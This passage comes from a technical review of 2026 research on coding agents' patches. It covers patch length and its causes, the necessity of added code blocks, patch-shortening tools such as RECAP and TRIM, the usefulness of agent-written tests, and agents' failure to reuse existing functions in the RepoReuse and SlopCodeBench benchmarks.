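They conclude from the last row of the table that telling a system to keep its patches small has little effect. The comparison can't support this, because designers may add such an instruction because their system writes long patches. When Zhu and colleagues added a preservation clause to otherwise identical requests, edits became smaller in every setting.

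The clearest evidence that an agent's design affects patch size comes from systems that use the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patches were larger than the developers' by 18% for Agentless, 21% for AutoCodeRover and 1,009% for SWE-agent. Leftover files account for much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Ceka and colleagues read the patches for 50 tasks and found that SWE-agent's were often needlessly complex. In one task they cite, the developer changed seven lines and an agent wrote 53 lines of fallback logic and attribute checks. However, SWE-agent's larger changes let it solve tasks that needed extensive edits, while Agentless sometimes fixed one faulty place and missed others.

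### Shortening the patch afterwards

Because the more capable designs tended to produce longer patches, Luo and colleagues left the agents unchanged and shortened the patches afterwards. Their tool, RECAP, gives a second model the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch, and asks it for a more concise patch. This second model, the refiner, is a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that they trained for this task.

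The training used pairs of long and short patches. Of the 5,540 examples, 1,227 pair two correct solutions to the same programming problem, one of which keeps more of the original code. In another 533, the long patch mixes a bug fix with unrelated work, and the short patch contains only the fix. The remaining 3,780 start from concise developer patches in SWE-bench's separate training set. GPT-5.2 produced the long versions of these by either inflating the developer's patch, for instance by adding needless helpers or re-implementing existing utilities, or writing ten long patches from scratch, of which the researchers kept the longest. The researchers also included 328 examples in which the patch is already concise and should be left alone.

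The refiner first learned to imitate the short patches. It then learned from pairs in which the developer's patch was preferred over a longer one the refiner had written. The second stage was essential, because after imitation alone the refined patches solved an average of 276 tasks across four host systems, fewer than the 293 the untrained model solved with the same input. After both stages they solved 332, compared with 325 for the original patches.

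RECAP has three modes. In the unconditional mode, it refines every patch. In the judge-guided mode, it refines only the patches that another model selects because they look wrong or seem safe to shorten. In the test-guided mode, it refines every patch, runs the tests, and reverts to the original if the refined patch fails.

The table shows each host system's excess in total changes, with solved tasks gained or lost in brackets. In the prompting column, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same input as the refiner but no special training.

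| Host system | Original patches | Prompting | RECAP, unconditional | RECAP, judge-guided | RECAP, test-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | +1% (−39) | −10% (+4) | −8% (+11) | −8% (+26) |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +42% (−30) | +25% (+24) | +32% (+22) | +52% (+42) |
| Moatless | +133% | +22% (−44) | +5% (−4) | +10% (−6) | +14% (+24) |
| OpenHands | +127% | +8% (−29) | −3% (+4) | +5% (+6) | +15% (+23) |

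Prompting removed most of the excess, but it broke too many repairs. The other baselines broke even more. Atomizer, a tool for separating mixed changes, lost between 160 and 217 solved tasks per system because it often discarded code that the repair needed. AdaPatcher and Ke and colleagues' PRepair lost between 49 and 102. These two tools faced a harder problem, however, because they had to write a repair without seeing the agent's patch and were designed for single functions.

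The test-guided results are better than RECAP would likely achieve in ordinary use. In this mode, RECAP ran the benchmark's own tests, so it could try a second patch and keep whichever one passed, without any risk of replacing a working patch with a failing one. A developer with a new bug usually has no such tests, so the other two modes are a better guide to how RECAP would perform.

In those modes, the net changes are small because broken and repaired patches largely offset each other. With Agentless, the unconditional mode broke 27 working patches and repaired 31 failing ones, a net gain of four. Across the four systems, that mode broke between 5% and 11% of the patches that had worked.

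Luo and colleagues take the repaired patches as evidence that excess code can itself cause failures. That may be true in some cases, but a second attempt by another model could repair a patch regardless of its length. The refiner repaired more of Agentless's patches, which were already close to the developers' in length, than of the much longer patches from Moatless (24 repaired) or OpenHands (23 repaired).

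### Patch length over time and its causes

In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the number of characters in agents' and developers' patches. To remove leftover files, they first deleted all new files, all changes to tests and everything that wasn't Python from both patches. New files can contain legitimate code, so deleting them probably hides some of the excess. They used solved tasks from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line.

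Patches were still longer than the developers' on average, and newer models tended to write longer ones. Newer models also tended to have a larger share of patches more than 1.5 times as long as the developer's, and this share exceeded 15% for every model. Patch length was only weakly related to how many tasks a model solved. This suggests that the link between rank and length in Luo and colleagues' comparison is due more to how the systems are built than to how capable their models are.

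Agents' patches are larger than developers' patches, but it is less certain that the gap has grown over time. The SWE-bench maintainers changed how mini-SWE-agent works between versions 1 and 2 and warn that results from the two are not necessarily comparable, so the change of harness could account for part of the trend. Shayanfar and colleagues also found that the median patches of a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, were close in length to the developers' patches in another harness.

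To find out what makes the patches longer, Wang and colleagues gave two model judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, every patch that solved its task but was longer than the developer's. A patch's extra length could have several causes.

| Cause | Share of longer patches | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | About 60% | The same logic in more lines, or new code where the developer used an existing function |
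| Scope creep | 50–65% | Unrequested features, reformatting, edits to unrelated code |
| Defensive code | 20–30% | Extra checks, error handling and fallbacks |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | Comments that explain obvious code |
| Over-engineering | About 10% | New classes, options or layers that the task doesn't need |

The figure for over-engineering is low partly because the category covers only needless architecture. In the phone number example, the validator class would count as over-engineering, but `clean_phone_number` would count as verbose implementation. The 60% for verbose implementation therefore includes some re-implementation, but the judges' labels don't show how much.

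Defensive code is less common in Wang and colleagues' study than in Zhu and colleagues' study, where 64% of the largest over-edits generalised a function defensively. Zhu and colleagues classified only extreme rewrites of short functions, while Wang and colleagues included any patch longer than the developer's, even by a few characters.

The judges also could not defend a long patch, because their instructions described the developer's patch as minimal and optimal and required them to give at least one cause for the extra length. The shares therefore describe what kind of code the models added. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tests whether patches need that code.

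The same judges separately compared the behaviour of all solved patches, which had passed the benchmark's tests, with that of the developers' patches. For every model, both judges found at least one difference in more than half of the patches. About 20% failed to do something that the developer's patch did, and more than 10% changed behaviour unrelated to the issue.

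## How much of the extra code a patch needs

The extra lines in an agent's patch may be useful tests or handle a case that the developer missed, so a patch twice as long as the developer's isn't necessarily half waste. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft removed pieces of agents' patches one at a time and checked whether the program still passed its tests. They examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 solved issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer feature requests across five programming languages.

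### Reverting one block at a time

The log of an agent's run records every edit but not the state of the files after each one, so the researchers start from the original files and repeat the edits in order, noting which step last wrote each line. If the result differs from the agent's submitted patch, they discard the run. On SWE-bench Verified they lost about 3% of the solved issues this way.

They then split the patch into blocks. A block is a stretch of changed lines in one file, and two stretches with only one unchanged line between them count as one block. A new file is a single block. For each block in turn, the researchers restore the original lines, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the task's tests. If a test now fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded. The score for the whole patch is its necessity precision:

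necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

The paper illustrates this with a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing when it receives an empty string but raises an error instead. The developer's fix adds two lines. The agent in the example submits four blocks:

| Block | When the agent wrote it | Tests after reverting it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input's type | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
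| Debugging message | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| Handling of the empty string | While fixing the bug | Fail | Needed |
| New name for a local variable | While polishing the fix | Pass | Unneeded |

Only one of the four blocks is needed, so the necessity precision is 0.25. A patch scores 1 if removing each block on its own makes a test fail.

SWE-bench overwrites the test files with its own before it grades a patch, so reverting an agent's test can't make anything fail, and even an excellent test would look unneeded. The researchers' main measure, code necessity, is therefore the same fraction without the blocks that contain tests, documentation, configuration, comments or formatting. They calculate it for each patch and average the results.

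### Mostly tests on SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, similar to the result in Luo and colleagues' comparison of 28 systems. But the developer patches leave out test files, and when those files are excluded from the models' patches too, the ratio was only 1.09. Counting only code, the median model changed fewer lines than the developers did, with a ratio of 0.86.

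Goel and colleagues count all of a patch's test edits, plus every unneeded block, as extra. By that definition, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and the rest were comments or formatting. The 61% includes good tests as well as pointless ones.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's (code necessity scores of 0.887 and 0.864). Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four left about the same amount, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

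These averages understate the unneeded code in both agents' and developers' patches. A patch with only one code block always scores 1, because reverting that block undoes the whole fix, and more than half of the agents' patches and half of the developers' have only one block. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' are unneeded, so the agents still do slightly better.

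### Why a stricter check reverses the result

A third of the developers' code could be reverted without failing the tests, probably because the tests don't exercise everything that code does. To check, the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the lines that reverting a block would change, and had it write short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. They ran these scripts on the agent's full patch, on that patch with the block reverted and on the developer's patch. The table shows the outcome for 3,559 code blocks that could be reverted without failing the tests.

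| How the developer's patch behaved | Share of blocks | Verdict on the block |
|---|---|---|
| Like the agent's full patch | 35.5% | Needed after all |
| Like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% | Unneeded, an unrequested change |
| Sometimes like each, or like neither | 8.5% | Unneeded |
| No script showed any effect of the block | 11.5% | Unneeded |

Under this check, code necessity rises from 0.887 to 0.925 for the agents and from 0.864 to 0.970 for the developers. Twelve models now score significantly below the developers, and none scores above them.

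The reversal is partly built into the check, which uses the developer's patch as the standard. An agent's untested block counts as needed only if it makes the program behave as the developer's patch does. A developer's block counts as needed if it has any effect, and 84% of the developers' blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded did have one. If an agent adds a sensible safeguard that the developer didn't think of, the check counts it as excess.

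Goel and colleagues also tried counting every block that changes behaviour as needed. The agents then score higher again, 0.978 to 0.970, but this measure is too generous because it counts the unwanted length limits in the phone number example as needed. It's therefore unclear whether agents or developers write more superfluous code. Agents do make changes nobody asked for, because about one in ten of all their code blocks changed the program's behaviour in a way that neither the tests nor the developer's patch called for.

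Reviewers also can't skip the code that the tests don't require. When the researchers reverted blocks of this code, they found that 89% affected the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on certain inputs. On one sample, the figure was 89% using GPT-6.1 Sol and 81% using a second model, Claude Opus 5.5.

No human has yet judged whether the blocks that the tests flagged as unneeded should be removed. The researchers instead checked whether each block lay outside every function the developer had touched. This was true of 43% of the flagged blocks, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. Patch size was no better than chance at identifying the flagged blocks.

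### More superfluous code in new features

On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits, tests 26% and documentation 12%. A new feature takes much more code than a typical bug fix, and the patches had about six times as many blocks. Code necessity was also lower, at 0.797 for the agents and 0.785 for the developers, so about a fifth of the code blocks in an average patch from either group were unneeded. The researchers didn't apply the stricter check to DeepSWE, and some of the blocks counted as unneeded probably do useful things that the tests don't cover.

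The choice of model makes a considerable difference on both benchmarks:

| Author of the patch | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Code necessity | Code lines relative to developer | Solved, DeepSWE | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 0.91 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 0.85 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
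| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 1.36 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.86 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.887 | 0.84 | 68.1% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.74 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Developers | – | 0.864 | 1.00 | – | 0.785 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet 0.34. Across all 18 models, code necessity on that benchmark was almost unrelated to how many issues a model solved (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, the same correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation is still −0.52 when each model is compared with others on the same task, so solving harder tasks, which need longer patches, explains little of it.

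The harness mattered much less. For each of three models, code necessity differed by at most 0.016 between patches from Claude Code and patches from Copilot CLI. Patch length varies greatly between harnesses, but what an agent puts into the fix itself seems to depend mostly on the model.

### Written with the fix or left over from the search

Agents wrote most of their unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified while writing the fix, so a harness that undid each failed debugging experiment would remove little of it. Goel and colleagues traced every code block to the step that last wrote it and labelled the step's purpose, mostly with the help of GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 83% came from steps that wrote the fix, 11% from steps that revised it, and only 154 blocks (about 4%) from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. These figures may slightly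 understate the role of debugging, because a block that an agent first wrote as an experiment and later touched up counts as part of the fix.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extra code to the agent's search for a solution. In one example, SWE-agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel over three rounds of editing and testing. It changed 21 lines, but three were enough to fix the leak, and those three matched the developer's fix. The rest were left over from the agent's other edits.

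The paper's tool, also called TRIM, removes all the edits from one round and runs the tests, then does the same for each file and finally for each edit. It shortened patches for kernel bugs by 17.9% to 32.9%, depending on the harness, excluding single-edit patches. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 20.0% of the lines that SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had changed in existing files.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Counting new files as well, TRIM removed 63.5% of the lines on SWE-bench Verified, and about half of the removed lines were scripts for reproducing the bug. Such scripts almost never survived in the Copilot CLI patches, most of which came from newer models. In the kernel patches, discarding whole rounds of editing accounted for only a third to two thirds of the total reduction. The remaining excess was in rounds that also contributed to the fix, which fits the Microsoft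 finding. Undoing failed experiments would therefore help with some agents but leave a good deal of unneeded code behind.

TRIM also confirms that the excess is unevenly spread. It found nothing to remove in 237 of 327 SWE-bench Verified patches.

### What the agents' tests catch

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests, and Goel and colleagues measured how well those tests catch bugs. They planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code for 271 issues, a technique known as mutation testing. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the tests that already existed in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests for the task. The agents' new or strengthened tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

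This is good evidence that the tests would catch later mistakes in the new code. It doesn't show that the new code is correct, because the agent wrote the tests to pass on its own code, and a planted bug counts as caught when a test that used to pass starts to fail. Some of the tests also check code that the task didn't need, as `test_rejects_short_number` does in the phone number example. In patches with both tests and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to things that only the unneeded code defines. Agents also seldom used a test to demonstrate the bug. The log recorded a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of the patches with tests.

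The tests don't seem to do much for the agent's own success either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told two models to write new test files and two others not to, then compared the results with ordinary runs on the same 500 issues. GPT-5.2, which rarely writes tests unless told to, solved 359 issues either way but produced 19.8% more output when told to write them. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% less input without new tests and solved 13 fewer issues, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were from 2025, and their test files were often more like debugging aids than lasting tests, with far more commands that print a value than commands that check one.

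### Tests in real pull requests

Outside benchmarks, agents have started including tests more often. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, the share of agents' pull requests that touch a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. All of January's pull requests came from Devin and most of July's came from Codex, but the share also rose among Codex's pull requests alone, from 31% in May to 58% in July. Pull requests with tests were several times larger than those without. The median was 133 changed lines against 39 for Codex, and 1,736 against 183 for Claude Code. Maintainers merged both kinds about equally often, except that they merged Devin's pull requests less often when they included tests.

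*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares merged pull requests made with and without an agent, using 114,134 of them from 391 Java projects. In a typical project, and for changes of equal size, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent's involvement changed tests, compared with 45.8% of the others. For pull requests of 50 lines, the shares were 56.4% and 43.8%, so a small change is more likely to include tests if an agent helped to write it. The overall shares were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because agents do more of their work in projects that test less. The agents' pull requests also added new tests more often and modified or deleted old ones less often, which makes the test suite grow faster.

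A pull request that includes tests may still leave its new code untested. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' tests with and without the agents' additions. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test changes increased the share of new lines run by tests in only 35.9% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases. Some of the Java code already had full coverage. That was rare in Python, where three quarters of the pull requests with no improvement contained new tests that ran other code. These results are much poorer than those on SWE-bench Verified, where 68.1% of planted bugs were caught, though the benchmark's well-tested projects and newer models may account for part of the difference.

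Error handling had the worst test coverage. In Python, 81.0% of the new lines that catch errors were never run by a test. Defensive checks are among the most common things that models add without being asked, and removing them will rarely make a test fail, even when they are useful. This is another reason to treat the share of unneeded code as an upper limit.

### Removing the unneeded code afterwards

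Goel and colleagues also tried ways to clean up patches without the benchmark's tests, which an agent wouldn't have for a new bug. In the self-audit, a model receives its finished patch, or occasionally that of a closely related model, and must justify or remove each block of code. In test-based pruning, a program reverts each block and leaves it out if the remaining patch still passes the tests the agent ran during its work. A safer variant also requires the project's existing tests to pass.

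In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded under the stricter check, and recall is the share of all unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 13.4% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 10.9% |
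| Removing only what self-audit and pruning both reject | 2,344 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 1.7% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removes is needed. The table also understates how often pruning breaks patches, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the program never removes. Pruning with both sets of tests broke about a quarter of the other 1,027. It also couldn't be used on most patches, usually because the agent's log contained no test command that the researchers could run again.

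The self-audit is the safer choice for everyday use, though it misses about two thirds of the unneeded code. The models were somewhat selective in what they removed. Among blocks the benchmark's tests didn't require, they dropped 40.5% of those that made unrequested changes, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour.

Stopping the agent when its own tests first pass removes little of the extra code. In 3,031 runs, the agent kept editing after that point. Cutting the patch off there reduced the number of code blocks only from 7,419 to 7,269, so the agent had already written nearly all the extra code by then.

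Mathai and colleagues got better results from pruning. TRIM broke three of the 93 SWE-bench Verified patches it shortened. However, they checked the shortened patches only with the tests for the reported bug, whereas Goel and colleagues also ran the tests for the rest of the program. Asking a model to shorten patches worked badly in the kernel experiments. Gemini 3 Flash removed at most 13.4% of the patch on average. Depending on the harness and instructions, between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for instance because the bug came back or the patch grew.

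### A duplicate function counts as needed

Necessity precision cannot detect re-implementation. In the phone number example, the agent's new signup code calls `clean_phone_number`, its duplicate of `normalize_phone`. Reverting the duplicate crashes signup and makes the tests fail, so the method counts the duplicate as needed.

The agent's patch would get a perfect code necessity score of 1, the same as the three-line fix. Only one unchanged line, `def signup(form):`, interrupts its changes to the signup file, so the duplicate function, the validator and the rebuilt form all belong to a single block. Reverting that block brings the original bug back. Smaller blocks wouldn't solve the problem, because the form calls the validator and the duplicate, and signup calls the form. Removing any one of the three breaks the program, even though a developer could fix the bug without any of them.

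The agents' 0.887 is therefore compatible with any amount of duplicated code. Pass rates don't reveal duplication either. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that duplicates accumulate while the share of passed tests barely changes. To show that `clean_phone_number` is unnecessary, one would have to call `normalize_phone` instead and see that the tests still pass, which requires knowing that `normalize_phone` exists.

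## Existing functions that agents read but do not call

Ma and colleagues gave each task in their benchmark, RepoReuse, a reference solution that calls the existing functions the task should build on. They could therefore check whether an agent's code called the same functions and whether the agent had read them first.

### Tasks built around existing functions

The researchers mapped which functions call which others in five mature Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these calls, starting from internal functions rather than the well-documented public ones, and picked a few functions that could plausibly work together. It then wrote a task around them, with a description of the desired behaviour, a reference solution and tests whose expected results came from running that solution. An automatic check confirmed that the reference solution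 calls the chosen functions and that an empty one fails the tests.

The benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks, or turns. In each turn the agent writes a new file with about three functions, and the file stays in the repository for the rest of the chain. From turn 2 onward, the reference solutions call an average of 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns. The agent works with its own versions of those earlier functions, even if they failed their tests.

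Each turn starts in a new session, so the agent doesn't remember earlier turns. From turn 2, however, the request lists every function the agent has written so far, with its location, inputs, results and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. The request never names the library's functions, so the agent has to find those itself.

The average request is about 2,570 characters long and specifies the file to create and the inputs, behaviour and exact return value of each function, so short prompts can't explain the duplication in this experiment. The request doesn't say which library functions to use, which is one way a prompt can be vague. But it names the agent's own functions, so this vagueness can't explain why an agent ignores those.

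### Counting calls, reads and copies

Ma and colleagues call each existing function that the reference solution uses a target. They count the targets separately for the library's functions and the agent's own:

reuse rate = targets that the agent's code calls / all targets

recall = targets whose source the agent read during the turn / all targets

Reading one line of a function's source is enough for recall, but seeing its file in a directory listing isn't.

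A target counts as re-implemented if the agent's code doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls, excluding Python's built-in functions. The rule covers only targets that call at least three other functions.

Here is an invented example. The online shop wants to import customers from a file. It already has a function `load_rows` for reading files, and another that registers one customer:

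```python
def register(name, phone):
    check_name(name)
    phone = normalize_phone(phone)
    save_user(name, phone)
    log_signup(name)
    send_welcome(name)
```

The reference solution calls both:

```python
def import_customers(path):
    for row in load_rows(path):
        register(row["name"], row["phone"])
```

The agent writes this instead:

```python
def import_customers(path):
    for row in load_rows(path):
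        check_name(row["name"])
        phone = normalize_phone(row["phone"])
        save_user(row["name"], phone)
        log_signup(row["name"])
```

The agent calls one of the two targets, `load_rows`, so its reuse rate is 50%. Suppose it read the source of `register` but learned about `load_rows` only from a call in another file. Its recall is then also 50%, although it didn't call the function it read. The agent's code calls four of the five functions that `register` calls, which is exactly 80%, so the rule counts `register` as re-implemented.

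The rule detects code that an agent has rebuilt from the same functions. If the agent had also written its own `clean_phone_number`, it would have called only three of the five functions, and the rule would have missed a worse duplicate. The rule would never count a copy of `normalize_phone`, because that function calls only built-in methods. The rule can also be too strict. If the shop doesn't want to send welcome emails to imported customers, the agent was right not to call `register`.

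### Reuse by model and harness

Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, for 3,000 turns in total. One harness was the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and the other was OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. In the table, the reuse rates, recall and share of turns solved are averages over all turns. The last column is the share of chains with at least one re-implemented target by turn 5.

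| Harness | Model | Reuse, library | Reuse, own functions | Recall, library | Turns solved | Chains with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 42.3% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 51.5% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 35.1% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
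| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 68.8% | 84.2% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 33.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.8% | 71.1% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GLM-5.3 | 55.3% | 71.7% | 47.2% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 48.9% | 67.7% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 57.3% |

The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, still failed to reuse 24.3% of the library functions and 13.6% of its own earlier ones. Qwen3.7-plus failed to reuse about half of the library functions and a third of its own. The model affected library reuse more than the harness did. Switching harnesses changed a model's library reuse by at most seven percentage points, while the models in OpenCode differed by up to 25.

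A reuse rate of 100% isn't necessarily the right goal. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each reference solution to call the gathered functions, and a good programmer might solve some of the tasks without calling all of them. Ma and colleagues didn't have humans attempt the tasks, so it's unclear how many of the missed targets a careful developer would have called.

### Never found, or found and not used

When agents fail to call a function they wrote earlier, they have nearly always read it and written new code anyway. Every combination read at least 98.9% of the earlier functions it could have reused in a given turn, but called only 67% to 86% of them.

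In turn 4 of one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The request for turn 5 listed this function and required a summary, for each category, of values centred this way. The agent read the function's source but rewrote the conversion, grouping and centring from scratch in 262 lines. The reference solution calls the function and uses 68 lines. The agent's version passed all ten tests.

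In turn 1, agents read 83.6% of the target library functions on average but called only 64.5%. Poor exploration must explain some of the misses, since agents often didn't open the functions. But even if agents called none of the functions they hadn't read, more than half of the misses were functions they had read.

By turn 5, library recall had fallen to 35.4%, which shows that agents explored less as the chain went on. The reuse rate for library functions fell only slightly, to 61.2%, so agents were calling at least a quarter of the library targets without reading them in that turn. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents had seen those functions in use in their own earlier files.

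Agents' reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% in turn 2 to 69.1% in turn 5, although they still read nearly all of them. Over the same turns, the number of earlier functions grew from about three to about twelve, so agents had more to keep track of.

Two features of the experiment probably make reuse harder than in an ordinary project. The researchers deleted the libraries' tests and git history, which could have revealed later changes or the conventions a task relies on, but developers often learn what a function does from its tests. The researchers also told agents not to modify existing files, so an agent that found a nearly suitable function couldn't add an option to it and sometimes had to write a wrapper or a new version.

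### Duplicates build up at a steady rate

The share of chains with a re-implemented target rose from 13.8% after turn 1 to 50.8% after turn 5. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the same turns, but don't give turn-by-turn figures.

The share of chains with a duplicate can only rise, because a chain counts from its first duplicate onward. The increase therefore doesn't mean that agents duplicate more in later turns. If 13.8% of the chains still without a duplicate had gained one in each turn, about 52% would have had one after five turns, almost exactly the share the researchers found. Later turns also contain more functions that an agent could duplicate. The duplicates did stay in the repository, however, because nothing in the experiment removed them.

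Reusing an agent's own code isn't always an improvement either. Qwen3.7-plus passed all the tests in only about 30% of turns, so many of its earlier functions were faulty. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that solved a task when it started from the developers' code but failed it when it started from its own, because it reused its earlier faulty logic. In RepoReuse, though, the agents never received the hidden test results, so known failures can't be why they rewrote their functions.

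### A list of functions or their full source code

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents reuse more when they know more about their earlier work. They ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode under three conditions, changing only the note in the request and keeping the agent's earlier files in the repository each time. The first condition had no note, the standard one listed the earlier functions and described what each does, and the third included the full source code of every earlier file.

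| Note in the request | Reuse, own functions | Recall, library | Tests passed | Chains with a duplicate by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| List of functions | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

The list more than doubled the agent's reuse of its own functions, while the full source code had no effect. When given the source, the agent apparently tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing it. The share of tests passed was nearly the same in all three conditions.

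The researchers point out that the comparison is confounded, because the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions and the source code didn't. All three requests contained a general instruction to reuse existing modules "where it makes sense", but only the list repeated this next to specific functions. The gain could come from the short format, the encouragement or both. A fourth condition, with the full source code and the same encouragement, would have separated the two effects. The experiment does show that access to the code isn't enough, since the agent with the full source could see everything it needed.

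The list also reduced the agent's reuse of library functions, from 58.9% without any note to 50.5%. The agent opened 13.5 files per turn with the list and 27.7 without a note, so it seems to have relied on the list and searched less for functions that weren't on it. The reference solutions use 2.4 of the agent's own functions and 1.9 library functions per turn, so the agent gained nearly one reused function of its own per turn and lost about a sixth of a library function. This suggests that a partial list of a project's helper functions may draw an agent's attention away from the helpers it leaves out.

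### Programs that agents extend themselves

RepoReuse prescribes each new file and forbids changes to old ones, so it can't show how agents organise a program they are free to restructure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets agents restructure their code. It has 36 problems, each of which starts from an empty folder and has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and must extend the program it wrote before, again without any memory of earlier sessions.

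In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The agent then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. The specifications prescribe only the program's external behavior, not its functions or files, and the agent never sees the tests. If it ties the early version too closely to Python, it will have to rewrite much of that code later.

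Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either structural duplicates of other lines or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. The researchers weight each function by its length:

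weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

A function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a weight of 160. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each also have a combined weight of 160. In a program of these eleven functions, erosion is 0.5.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs and erosion in 77%. Most of the added verbosity was duplication. Structural duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

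None of the 15 models in the main comparison solved a problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Many of the programs were therefore both untidy and incorrect, so unlike RepoReuse, the benchmark provides little evidence about duplication in working code.

### Copying where refactoring was due

Many of these duplicates appear because the agent edits existing code too little. It pastes a modified copy of a function beside the original, when a small change to the original would have served both purposes. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski's post about an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems, follows an example through a program that simulates digital circuits.

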